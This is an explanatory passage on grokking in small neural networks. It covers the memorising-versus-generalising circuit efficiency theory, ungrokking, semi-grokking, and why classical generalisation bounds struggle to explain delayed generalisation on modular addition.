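3. The generalising circuit develops more slowly.

The memorising circuit then dominates early in training because it is fast, and the generalising circuit dominates later because it is cheap.

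### A simulation with two circuits

To check that these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues built a model so simple that it contains nothing else. Its two circuits are fixed lookup tables, and training only adjusts their strengths, $w_G$ for the generalising circuit and $w_M$ for the memorising one. On a training example, both circuits add their strength to the logit of the right answer. On a test example, the generalising circuit supports the right answer and the memorising circuit supports a wrong one. All other logits are zero. With 113 possible answers, the losses before the weight penalty are

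$$L_{\text{train}} = -\ln\frac{e^{w_G+w_M}}{e^{w_G+w_M}+112} \qquad L_{\text{test}} = -\ln\frac{e^{w_G}}{e^{w_G}+e^{w_M}+111}$$

The training loss depends only on the sum of the circuits' strengths, not on which circuit supplies the logits. The test answers become correct when $w_G$ exceeds $w_M$.

The penalty is what distinguishes the circuits during training. Let $P_G$ and $P_M$ be the parameter norms that the circuits need for a strength of 1. In a network with $\kappa$ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$, so a strength of $w$ requires a norm of $w^{1/\kappa}P$. The penalty is therefore

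$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(P_G^2\,w_G^{2/\kappa} + P_M^2\,w_M^{2/\kappa}\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay.

To make the generalising circuit slower to learn, Varma and colleagues wrote each circuit's strength as a product of two numbers, $w = uv$, and trained $u$ and $v$ separately. Both circuits start with $u = 0$, but $v$ starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and at 0.005 for the generalising one. The gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$, and the change in $u$ is multiplied by $v$ again to give the change in $w$. The generalising circuit's strength, $w_G$, therefore grows $200^2$ = 40,000 times more slowly at first than the memorising circuit's, $w_M$.

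| Simulation | $P_G$, $P_M$ | Starting $v$ (generalising, memorising) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 1, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Grokking: $w_G$ starts to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and replaces $w_M$ |
| Generalising circuit less efficient | 4, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Test loss stays high |
| Equal speed | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | Test loss falls together with training loss |

In the first simulation, the total norm falls as the generalising circuit takes over, as it does in real networks with weight decay. But the simulation only shows that the three conditions are sufficient for grokking. Varma and colleagues set the difference in speed by hand, and real circuits are not lookup tables with adjustable output strength.

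The model also has an exact solution. If $\kappa$ is below 2, the total loss is lowest when

$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \Big(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\Big)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

The simulations used $\kappa = 1.2$, which makes the exponent 3. A generalising circuit that needs half the norm therefore ends up eight times as strong as the memorising circuit, which never disappears completely. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit gets all the strength.

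### The critical dataset size

Nanda and colleagues argue that each added training example gives a memorising circuit more to store but doesn't make the general algorithm any more complex. A memorising circuit should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit should stay as efficient because it already predicts new examples correctly.

Varma and colleagues call the number of examples at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient the critical dataset size. They expect a network to grok if it trains on more examples than this, and to keep memorising if it trains on fewer. Some tasks may have no critical size, because even the complete table has too few examples to make memorising less efficient than generalising.

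The critical dataset size should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Stronger decay multiplies the penalty on parameter norm by the same factor for both circuits, and $\lambda$ does not appear in the formula for $w_G/w_M$. This assumes that the circuit that needs less parameter norm at one logit size needs less at every logit size. Weight decay can still affect how long the network takes to generalise.

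### Memorising gets more expensive with more data

To test the first prediction, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contain only one kind of circuit. They trained some networks on random labels, which follow no rule, so these networks could only memorise. To get networks that only generalise, they trained on large parts of the addition table and kept only those in which waves in $a+b-c$ made up more than 95% of the norm of the logits. They varied the random seed, the weight decay and the number of examples, and recorded the parameter norm and the logit of the right answer each time.

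When networks with similar logits were compared, the norm rose with the number of training examples among memorisers but stayed flat among generalisers, as the theory predicts. This is the most direct evidence that memorising becomes less efficient with each added example, a premise that Nanda and Lieberum found plausible but couldn't explain.

However, the results varied a lot between seeds. Memorisers had a much wider range of norms than generalisers, and at the extremes some were more efficient than the generalising networks. Varma and colleagues suggest that many circuits can carry out the same algorithm with different efficiency. For example, networks that use different frequencies for Fourier multiplication might need different norms.

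Random labels also imperfectly reproduce the memorising in a normal run. Since $a+b = b+a$, a network can store one sum for both $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$, but it can't do this when the labels are random. Varma and colleagues note that networks memorise both with and without this shortcut. The random-label networks may therefore overstate how inefficient it is to memorise real sums.

### Generalisation can be undone

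The second prediction is more surprising. If a network that has learned the general algorithm continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution. The network should then go back to memorising, even though it already gets every remaining training example right. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

The experiment trained networks on the complete addition table, then continued training them on small subsets of it. It used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each. Training accuracy stayed perfect throughout. Accuracy on pairs outside the subset fell from 100% to nearly zero with the smallest subsets, and settled between those values with intermediate ones. This final accuracy changed sharply within a narrow range of subset sizes, as predicted.

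Networks often lose old skills when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. These networks had nothing new to learn, and they forgot sums they had known simply because those sums were no longer in the training data. This is hard to explain if grokking happens only because the general algorithm takes a long time to find, since these networks had already found it.

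Class-wide bounds don't predict ungrokking either. The network makes no mistakes on the small subset before or after it ungroks, so a class-wide bound calculated from that subset has the same value both times.

The third prediction is that the final accuracy after ungrokking does not depend on the strength of weight decay. The curves for different strengths almost coincided. Varma and colleagues also tried nine other tasks, including other modular operations and permutations. Accuracy often fell to nearly zero, and on most of the tasks the point where it fell again did not depend on weight decay.

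Together, these results are the strongest evidence for the theory. The vaguer claim that weight decay favours simple solutions does not predict that there is a threshold, or that changing the strength of weight decay does not move it.

### Partial generalisation near the critical size

If both circuits are about equally efficient, the network might end up with a mixture of the two. Its test accuracy would then rise long after it had memorised the training data but stop at a middling level. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. Their theory doesn't strictly imply that it will happen, because training might instead leave only one circuit. In the simulation, the outcome depends on $\kappa$, and the theory doesn't determine what value suits a real network.

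Semi-grokking is hard to observe because the time to generalise rises very steeply as the training set shrinks, and the critical dataset size varies with the random seed. The experiment therefore used 200 networks trained from scratch, ten for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six had clearly semi-grokked by the end of training, and one of the examples shown reached 83% test accuracy.

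Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised completely. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The parameter norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had produced a still more efficient generalising circuit, and that many of the six would also have generalised fully with more time. If so, semi-grokking is often a long intermediate stage rather than a stable balance between two circuits.

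*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports semi-grokking in a separate set of experiments on modular addition, with 11 seeds for each combination of model size and dataset size. For a model with a hidden size of 64, semi-grokking occurred when the dataset had between 2,000 and 3,000 training examples. The range was about 1,000 examples wide for every model size tested.

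### How well defined is the critical size?

The critical size depends on how one measures it. Varma and colleagues saw about 70% test accuracy both in a network trained from scratch on around 2,000 examples and in networks that had ungrokked on only 800 to 1,000. If relative efficiency alone decided the outcome, both methods should give the same critical size. They conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

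They also found that, on small training sets, networks that started from the general algorithm always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. So training from scratch doesn't reliably find the solution with the lowest total loss. The theory predicts which solution that is, but not whether training will reach it.

Before these estimates, it was unclear why Nanda and colleagues' network failed to generalise within 40,000 epochs when it trained on 20% of the table, or about 2,550 pairs. That is above both estimates, so the network probably needed more time rather than more data. Training on 10%, or about 1,280 pairs, falls between the two estimates, so the theory gives no clear answer.

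Others have found thresholds too, though a threshold alone is weaker evidence than a measured difference in efficiency. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), small transformers trained on modular addition memorised without generalising when they had fewer than a certain number of examples. Above that number, the time to generalise fell from 3,500 steps to 500 as the data increased, while the time to memorise hardly changed. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that, in networks with only 12,000 parameters, the share of the table needed for grokking depends more on the modulus than on how the task combines its inputs. The efficiency theory doesn't predict where the threshold should be for a new task, so it neither predicted this result nor conflicts with it.

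How fast a network groks can depend on the ratio between kinds of examples rather than the total number. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) applies the theory to a transformer that learns individual facts and inferred facts, which follow from combining the individual ones. Its memorising circuit has to store both kinds, while its generalising circuit has to store at most twice the number of individual facts. The network grokked faster when there were more inferred facts for each individual fact. Enlarging the dataset without changing that ratio made no difference, which makes sense if the amount each circuit has to store grows in the same proportion.

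### Are there only two kinds of solution?

The theory depends on a gap between memorising circuits and generalising ones. If the network could move through a series of circuits, each slightly more general and more efficient than the last, we would expect test accuracy to rise gradually.

This point came up in an earlier debate about the blog post *Hypothesis* (Pope, 2022), which argued that gradient descent prefers general circuits because more of the training examples reinforce them, and that narrow circuits gradually combine into more general ones. Rohin Shah, who later worked on the efficiency theory, replied in a comment that this is probably how most networks learn, and why most of them don't grok. He thought grokking was first seen on abstract mathematical tasks because they might have "only two solutions", with nothing in between. It also isn't clear how Pope's mechanism would explain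 why a network loses the general circuit in ungrokking, since every example in the smaller training set still reinforces that circuit.

But the two-circuit picture is a simplification even for modular addition, the task that suits it best, because some solutions fall between memorising and fully generalising. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained transformers on addition and found that test accuracy was above chance well before grokking. It matched the share of test pairs that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the swapped pair in its training data. On division, where swapping doesn't work, accuracy before grokking was near zero. The long plateaus in Varma and colleagues' runs also suggest that there are several generalising circuits with different efficiencies.

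### Two competing groups of neurons

The main experiment by Merrill and colleagues used a different task, called sparse parity. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the right answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn which three from the training examples. It had one layer of 1,000 neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples with weight decay.

To find out which neurons mattered, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons one by one, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two. Shortly before test accuracy jumped, the norm of these few neurons started to grow rapidly, while the norm of the others decayed.

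This result fits the idea that training moves weight from one circuit to another. It doesn't test efficiency, because Merrill and colleagues didn't measure how much norm each group needs for a given output. It also shows again that compactness can mean different things. Six or eight neurons match two constructions known to compute the parity of three numbers, but four neurons are enough, and none of the runs found that solution.

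### Random and corrupted labels

Varma and colleagues say their results "gesture at a resolution" of the puzzle posed by Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments. A network's ability to memorise doesn't matter if, on real labels, memorising is less efficient than generalising.

This answer depends on weight decay, but the networks in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison had none, and one of them still reached about 86% test accuracy on real labels. Varma and colleagues suggest that other forms of regularisation, including gradient descent's own tendency towards small norms, might have a similar effect, but they didn't test this. The answer also assumes that an efficient generalising circuit exists. Fourier multiplication is such a circuit for modular addition, but nobody has identified one for photographs.

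*To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) studied training data that mixes real and random labels. The researchers trained a two-layer network with 500 neurons on half of the addition table for modulus 97, with 35% of the training labels (about 1,650) replaced by random ones. No general rule fits the randomly labelled examples, so the network can fit them only by memorising them.

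Without weight decay, the network learned the corrupted labels and also answered nearly all test pairs correctly. Doshi and colleagues then measured how strongly each neuron's weights concentrated on a single frequency, and found two separate groups of neurons. When they removed the least periodic neurons first, the network stopped reproducing the corrupted labels but still added correctly, and removing the most periodic neurons first had the opposite effect. This is better evidence for separate circuits than a change in accuracy alone, because it shows that each can work without the other.

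With enough weight decay, almost all the neurons became periodic. Training accuracy first reached nearly 100% and then fell to about 65%, while test accuracy stayed at 100%. For the corrupted examples, the network now gave the true sums instead of the corrupted labels it had trained on. The efficiency theory explains this well. Fitting each corrupted label requires extra weight norm, and if weight decay penalises norm strongly enough, the total loss is lower when the network doesn't fit that label.

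Here the strength of weight decay does matter. This is consistent with the third prediction, which concerns two circuits that both fit all the training data, because the general circuit doesn't fit the corrupted labels. Stronger weight decay also let the network generalise from a smaller share of the table, which is harder to reconcile with that prediction. But training lasted only 2,000 steps in these experiments, so stronger decay may have helped the networks generalise before training ended without changing the critical size.

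### When generalisation is lost again

On the same task, Doshi and colleagues found that very strong weight decay kept shrinking the weights towards zero after the network had generalised, until both training and test accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

Networks can also lose generalisation without weight decay. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, far longer than usual. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to around 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking. When they repeated the run with slight weight decay, test accuracy dipped slightly and then stayed close to its peak.

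This differs from the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues predicted, because the training set stayed the same. Prakash and Martin point out that the efficiency theory assumes weight decay, so it doesn't cover this case. The case therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it shows that a network can leave a generalising solution for reasons outside the theory.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found the same pattern in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They also measured the frequencies in its embedding, which show what happened to the Fourier circuit. Three frequencies (6, 16 and 49) dominated throughout.

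| | Before grokking | At peak accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 13% | 100% | 60% |
| Share of the embedding's squared weights at the three frequencies | 28% | 89% | 12% |

Accuracy after the collapse is still above chance, which is less than 1% on this task, although Prakash and Martin describe the collapse as "back to chance". Averaged over all pairs, the network's logits still follow waves at the same three frequencies, and the strongest wave has about 48 times as much power as at peak accuracy. The Fourier circuit therefore seems to have survived, with something else overriding it on many pairs. Prakash and Martin don't report the weight decay for this run, but the attention keys varied far more after the collapse than before it, which suggests that little was limiting the size of the weights.

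In the main experiment on digits, the parameter norm did not track these changes. Without weight decay, it rose throughout, both as test accuracy improved and as test accuracy got worse. In a variant with smaller initial weights, the average norm was 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 while the network generalised and 27.6 after the collapse. The norm in that variant was much larger after the collapse, but it hardly changed when test accuracy rose from 49% to 89%.

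Prakash and Martin found a better signal in a few extremely large individual weights, which can still be detected after the entries of a weight matrix are shuffled. In the addition network, this signal appeared only after generalisation had begun to fail. In the digit network, one of the large patterns in the first layer came to resemble a handwritten 8, as if the network had started to store particular examples.

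None of this measures efficiency, which is the size of the logits for a given norm. A network can become more efficient while its norm rises, if its logits rise faster. This distinction may also explain why studies of the norm seem to disagree. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) found that five networks of the same width all grokked at a similar average weight size, even though one took 6.9 times as long as another. Yet *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* found almost no correlation (0.06) between the norm and the time a network takes to grok. These findings can both be true if networks generalise once their weights shrink to a certain size, but the weights shrink at different speeds in different networks. The second paper predicts a much stronger correlation, above 0.5, between the speed of shrinking and the delay, but leaves this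 to future experiments.

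## Do bounds that measure the weights do better?

In the running example, the sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and drops sharply during cleanup, while every training answer stays correct. Unlike a class-wide bound, a bound that depends on the size of the weights can therefore change between epochs 1,400 and 14,000.

### From the whole class to the learned network

A bound that measures the weights starts from a smaller class, containing only the networks whose parameter norm is at most some number $B$. The Rademacher complexity of this class grows with $B$, as it did for linear functions, where it was at most $BR/\sqrt{N}$. We have to choose $B$ before looking at the data, so we apply the bound to a series of classes at once, with $B$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and divide the failure probability $\delta$ among them. We then use the bound for the smallest class that contains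 the trained network. This makes the bound's logarithmic term slightly larger, but it lets the complexity term depend on the network that training found.

As with linear classifiers, the norm must be compared with the margin. For a network with $L$ layers and no biases, many bounds therefore use a normalised margin, such as the smallest margin on the training set divided by the $L$-th power of the norm. This normalised margin is close to what Varma and colleagues call circuit efficiency, so a margin bound is the closest result in classical theory to a proof that efficient circuits generalise.

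### The kernel regime

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved a result of this kind for modular addition, and a second theorem about why networks fail early in training. Their network has two layers, and each neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. In the main version of the task, the network receives three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and must output $p$ if $a + b = c$ modulo $p$, and 0 otherwise. There are $p^3$ possible inputs. The baseline is a network that always outputs 0, which has an average squared error of $p$.

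Early in training, the weights $\theta$ of a wide network are still close to their starting values $\theta_0$, and its output is roughly

$$f(\theta; x) \approx f(\theta_0; x) + \nabla f(\theta_0; x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(\theta_0; x)$ is a list of features of the input, fixed by the random starting weights. While this approximation holds, the network is in the kernel regime, where it behaves like a linear model on those features. The name comes from the kernel $K(x, x') = \nabla f(\theta_0; x)\cdot\nabla f(\theta_0; x')$, which measures how similar the features of two inputs are. Training can then only add to the starting function a weighted sum of the functions $K(x_i, \cdot)$, one for each training input $x_i$.

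Such a model can fit its training data. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that it can reach zero training loss once the number of neurons exceeds roughly $N/p$, apart from a logarithmic factor. But it can't learn addition unless it sees a constant fraction of all the triples. For a kernel method that treats all symbols alike, the proof gives

$$\frac{\text{expected test loss}}{\text{baseline}} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{p} - \frac{N}{p^3}\,e^{2/(p-1)}$$

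where the test loss is an average over all triples, including those used for training. With $p = 113$ and 30% of the triples, the right-hand side is about 0.69. A lookup table that gave the right output for those 30% and 0 for everything else would score 0.70, so a kernel method can hardly beat pure memorisation.

The proof uses the symmetry of the task:

1. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, and its random starting weights favour none of them. If we rename the symbols in the training data, training produces the same network with its symbols renamed. The expected loss on the addition table is therefore the same as the average loss over all tables that we get by shuffling the names of $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately.
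2. The kernel method has $N$ fixed functions to work with. Only the weights in their sum depend on the labels.
3. If we write each correct triple as 1 and every other as 0, a shuffled table has a total squared size of $p^2$. Its constant part accounts for only $p$ of this. The rest varies so much from table to table that each additional function captures at most about $1/p$ on average.
4. So $N$ functions capture at most about $p + N/p$ out of $p^2$. This is a substantial share only if $N$ is a substantial share of $p^3$.

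A network that has left the kernel regime can escape this limit because its features then depend on the labels it has seen.

The theorem concerns squared error, and Mohamadi and colleagues point out that a model can have a large squared error and still give the right answers. If the target for the right answer were 1, and a model gave that answer a score of 0.01 and every other answer 0, it would classify everything correctly and still have 98% of the baseline loss. So the theorem doesn't prove that test accuracy must be low in the kernel regime, though Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for accuracy.

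### Small weights are enough

The other theorem covers networks that fit the training data with small weights. "Small" here refers to the largest single weight, in absolute value, and not to the parameter norm. Suppose that the network has at least $8p$ neurons. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network with zero training loss whose largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest possible satisfies

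$$\frac{\text{test loss}}{\text{baseline}} \;\le\; C\,\frac{p^2}{N}\Big(\ln^3 N + \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. Apart from the logarithms, it is enough for $N$ to be somewhat larger than $p^2$, which is a fraction of order $1/p$ of all the triples.

Rademacher complexity does most of the work in the proof:

1. A neuron contributes $v(w \cdot x)^2$ to the output, which we can rewrite as a sum of four cubes of linear functions. If no weight exceeds $r$, these linear functions stay between $-3r$ and $3r$, where the slope of a cube is at most $27r^2$. A standard lemma then limits the complexity of each cube to $27r^2$ times that of a linear function, for which the bound $BR/\sqrt{N}$ gives $3r\sqrt{p/N}$. For a network with $M$ neurons, the total is at most $324\,M r^3\sqrt{p/N}$.
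2. When the training loss is zero, a theorem by Srebro and colleagues limits the test loss to roughly the square of this complexity, times $\ln^3 N$.
3. A network that computes every sum exactly needs only $8p$ neurons and no weight above 1. Its neurons use sines and cosines, as in Fourier multiplication. Replacing each neuron with $k$ copies lets every weight shrink by a factor of $\sqrt[3]{k}$, so the smallest possible $r$ keeps $Mr^3$ at or below about $8p$ however wide the network is.
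4. Inserting $8p$ for $Mr^3$ gives a test loss of order $p^3\ln^3 N/N$, or $p^2\ln^3 N/N$ relative to the baseline.

Before step 3, the bound applies to any network with zero training loss and is proportional to the sixth power of the network's largest weight. If further training halved the largest weight, the bound would fall by a factor of 64.

The exact network in step 3 uses every frequency, unlike the five-frequency network in the running example. It needs them all because zero squared error requires a score of exactly 0 for every wrong answer, and a few waves can't cancel completely at all of them. The theorem therefore favours small individual weights rather than few components.

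Mohamadi and colleagues chose the largest weight because of how AdamW works. Xie and Li had proved that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a point that meets the standard conditions for minimising the loss among networks with no weight above $1/\lambda$ in absolute value, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The running example uses full-batch AdamW with a weight decay of 1, so the limit is 1. This partly answers the worry that AdamW may not minimise the sum of squared weights, since it suggests that AdamW controls the largest weight instead.

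### Classification and the experiments

When the network chooses one of $p$ answers for each pair $(a, b)$, as in the running example, there are only $p^2$ possible examples. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a network of width proportional to $p$ with a nearly maximal normalised margin has an error rate of order $\sqrt{p^{5/3}/N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. It therefore needs about $p^{5/3}$ pairs, a fraction of order $1/p^{1/3}$ of the table. The proof uses a PAC-Bayes bound instead of Rademacher complexity. This bound is tighter for networks whose answers stay the same when random noise is added to the weights.

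Both upper bounds are conditional on training finding a network with small weights or a large normalised margin. The evidence that it does so comes from experiments:

- With squared error, gradient descent and a weak penalty on the largest weight, networks of width $4p$ generalised from $2p^{2.25}$ triples. For $p = 113$, that would be about 6% of all triples. The largest weight after grokking didn't grow with $p$, as the theorem requires.
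- With cross-entropy, networks trained on $2p^{5/3}$ pairs showed the same pattern. For $p = 113$, that would be about 5,280 pairs, or 41% of the table.
- In both versions of the task, the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed drastically. The same happened in a one-layer transformer.
- Smaller starting weights narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy and eventually closed it, but training then took longer.

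The third result supports the claim that these networks memorise while still in the kernel regime. Some researchers think the later change of features causes the delay.

### Networks built from sine waves

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, studied networks that add $m$ numbers modulo $p$ using neurons that apply a sine instead of ReLU. Two sine neurons can do this exactly for any fixed $m$, whereas the number of ReLU neurons needed grows in proportion to $m$.

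For two-layer networks with $M$ neurons, Huang and Li bounded the Natarajan dimension and obtained a guarantee of order $\sqrt{Mp/N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A sine network with a small, fixed number of neurons therefore needs only about $p$ examples, which is close to the minimum for any learning method with this kind of symmetry. This class-wide bound is useful because the class is small, with only $2p$ weights per neuron. It doesn't help with a network large enough to memorise its training set.

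Some margin bounds for wide networks don't depend on the number of neurons. If a sine network fits the training data with a normalised margin above some constant, its error rate is at most of order $p/\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The margin is normalised by the size of the output weights alone, because a sine never exceeds 1, however large its input.

The corresponding guarantee for ReLU networks is much weaker. Even for two summands, its formula is about 2,600 times larger, and it grows faster than exponentially with $m$. Huang and Li attribute this growth to their proof, which relies on an inefficient hand-built network similar to the Pizza algorithm. The ReLU networks they trained had much larger margins with far fewer neurons.

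They also tested whether margins track accuracy. As they increased weight decay through a moderate range, the normalised margins of wide networks grew and test accuracy improved. Very strong weight decay stopped the networks from fitting the training data. This is evidence that the bounds measure something relevant, although the test compared networks trained with different settings rather than one network at different points in training.

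### How large are the guarantees?

None of these theorems comes with a numerical guarantee for the running example, but we can estimate what they would give by setting every unspecified constant to 1. The regression bound then becomes $(p^2/N)\ln^3 N$. With all $113^3$ = 1,442,897 triples,

$$\frac{113^2}{113^3}\,\ln^3(1{,}442{,}897) \approx \frac{14.18^3}{113} \approx 25$$

So even with as many training examples as there are triples, the bound is about 25 times the loss of a network that always outputs 0. If $N = p^3$, the expression falls below 1 only once $p$ reaches about 30,000. The real constants are also far from 1. The proof squares both the 324 and the 8, which multiplies the result by several million.

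The table gives the same kind of estimate for the other two bounds, without their logarithmic factors. In the regression row, each pair counts as 113 triples.

| Bound | Expression | 3,830 pairs | Whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, relative to baseline loss | $(p^2/N)\ln^3 N$ | 64 | 25 |
| Classification, error rate | $\sqrt{p^{5/3}/N}$ | 83% | 45% |
| Sine network, error rate | $p/\sqrt{N}$ | 183% | 100% |

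One missing factor of $\sqrt{\ln N}$, about 3, would raise the 83% well above 100%, so the figure is less informative than it looks. For two summands, the sine bound can't fall below 100% until the sample is as large as the whole table. It becomes useful for longer sums, where the number of possible inputs is far larger than $p^2$.

These theorems therefore explain how the amount of data needed grows with $p$ and why small weights matter, but they don't certify that the network in the running example generalises.

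### Norms can grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter tested norm-based bounds on real networks and found a more basic weakness. Two widely used bounds for deep networks take the product of the spectral norms of all the layers (the most that each layer's matrix can stretch a vector), multiply it by a measure of how far the weights have moved from their starting values, and divide by the margin and by $\sqrt{N}$.

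Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on different numbers of handwritten digits until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to $N^{-0.43}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. But the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $N$, and the bounds grew at least as fast as $N^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the test error would fall to 37% of its earlier value while the bounds rose almost fivefold. A parameter-counting bound would have fallen as $N$ grew.

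This happened when training used one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. They may also do better on modular addition. Varma and colleagues found that the norm rises with the number of training examples in networks that memorise, but stays flat in networks that generalise. If the norm and the margin both stay flat, the $\sqrt{N}$ in the denominator makes the bound fall with more training examples, as it should.

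### Samples on which a good network fails

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem about uniform convergence goes further, because it also covers bounds that give each function its own value. Their simplest example shows how a classifier can generalise well even though no such bound can guarantee that it will. Each input has a few useful features and a very large number of random ones, and the classifier learns a weight for every feature in a single step of gradient descent.

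The useful features add about 4 to the score of the right label for every input. The random features add about 32 for a training example, because the classifier has in effect memorised that example's noise, and almost nothing for a new one. The right label therefore scores about 36 on training data and about 4 on new data, and the classifier labels both correctly.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the score to $4 - 32 = -28$, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. The altered sample was as likely to be drawn as the original, so a bound can't exclude it as rare. Uniform convergence compares each learned function with nearly all possible samples, including this one, so the gap it measures is almost 100%.

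Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 neurons, trained to tell apart points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point, although it did well on random test points. They conjecture that deep networks often learn a function that is simple overall but has many small irregularities around the training data.

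The final network in the running example doesn't have this problem. It adds every pair in the table correctly, so its training error equals its true error for any sample of pairs. Cleanup removes the network's memorised part, which resembles the noise in the linear classifier. This fits their disclaimer that uniform convergence may still work with weight decay, but nobody has proved that it works for this network.

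Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned function. If $h$ is the learned function and $g$ the substitute, the average gap between test and training loss splits into three parts:

$$\big[\text{test}(h) - \text{test}(g)\big] + \big[\text{test}(g) - \text{training}(g)\big] + \big[\text{training}(g) - \text{training}(h)\big]$$

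Uniform convergence is only needed to bound the middle part. In linear regression with more features than examples, for instance, the smallest-norm solution also fits the noise in the labels, and no useful uniform bound covers it. A uniform bound does cover the substitute, which is the solution that training would have found without the noise. Negrea and colleagues had to add a stronger condition to this result after another researcher found an error. They also built a substitute for a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's.

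This lets uniform convergence serve as one step of a proof, but the other two parts of the sum need a separate argument. In the running example, a natural substitute would be the network with only its key frequencies kept. Its test loss differs greatly from the full network's during circuit formation, but hardly at all after cleanup. Most of the change would therefore come from the first part of the sum, which uniform convergence doesn't explain.

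### Do complexity measures track test error in practice?

A measure that gives poor guarantees could still predict generalisation well. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks trained with systematically varied settings. Some measures looked promising, while others failed surprisingly.

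Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that this study mostly covered measures based on norms and flatness (how little the loss changes when the weights change), and judged them by their average performance. A follow-up by Dziugaite and colleagues found that averages can mislead, because a measure may respond correctly to some changes in the training set-up and badly to others. *Position* (2025) also argues that many generalisation measures are fragile.

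The results on grokking are similarly mixed. Among networks that generalised late, the parameter norm fell before the jump in the running example, but rose in Notsawo and colleagues' networks with an ℓ1 penalty and in Prakash and Martin's digit network without weight decay. In the last two cases, a bound based on the sum of squares would have risen when it should have fallen, unless the margins grew fast enough to compensate.

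### No bound is tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how accurate such measures can be. It calls a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. If a class has VC dimension $d$ and the training set has at most $d/2$ examples, no estimate of the error that uses only the class, the training set and the learned function is uniformly tight. Every such estimate is wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

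In the running example, the network at epoch 1,400 computes a table that agrees with addition on the training pairs and differs from it on most others. Its error is high if addition is the true rule, but would be zero if the true rule were the network's own table, with the same weights and training pairs. A bound computed only from the network and the sample must give the same value in both cases, so it can't be tight in both.

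The problem remains even if a bound also takes the training algorithm into account. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns certain rich sets of rules well, no bound for that algorithm can be tight for every distribution. One of their examples, which is close to modular addition, is an algorithm that learns a suitable subset of the linear functions modulo 11. Any method of estimating its error can be wrong by at least 45 percentage points for some distribution.

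These results don't rule out a bound that is tight for addition and loose for arbitrary tables. Such a bound would be good enough, since nobody needs a tight guarantee for a table that follows no rule. Gastpar and colleagues recommend working on bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about which existing norm-based bounds their first theorem covers.

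### Which part of the classical theory survives

Complexity terms that depend on the whole class can't predict grokking, because the class contains the memorising network throughout training. Rademacher complexity is still useful when applied to a smaller class. Mohamadi and colleagues applied it to networks with small weights, and some proofs about grokking in linear models use it in the same way for the final state. The regression theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues is a restricted form of uniform convergence, since it covers every network with zero training loss and a small enough largest weight.

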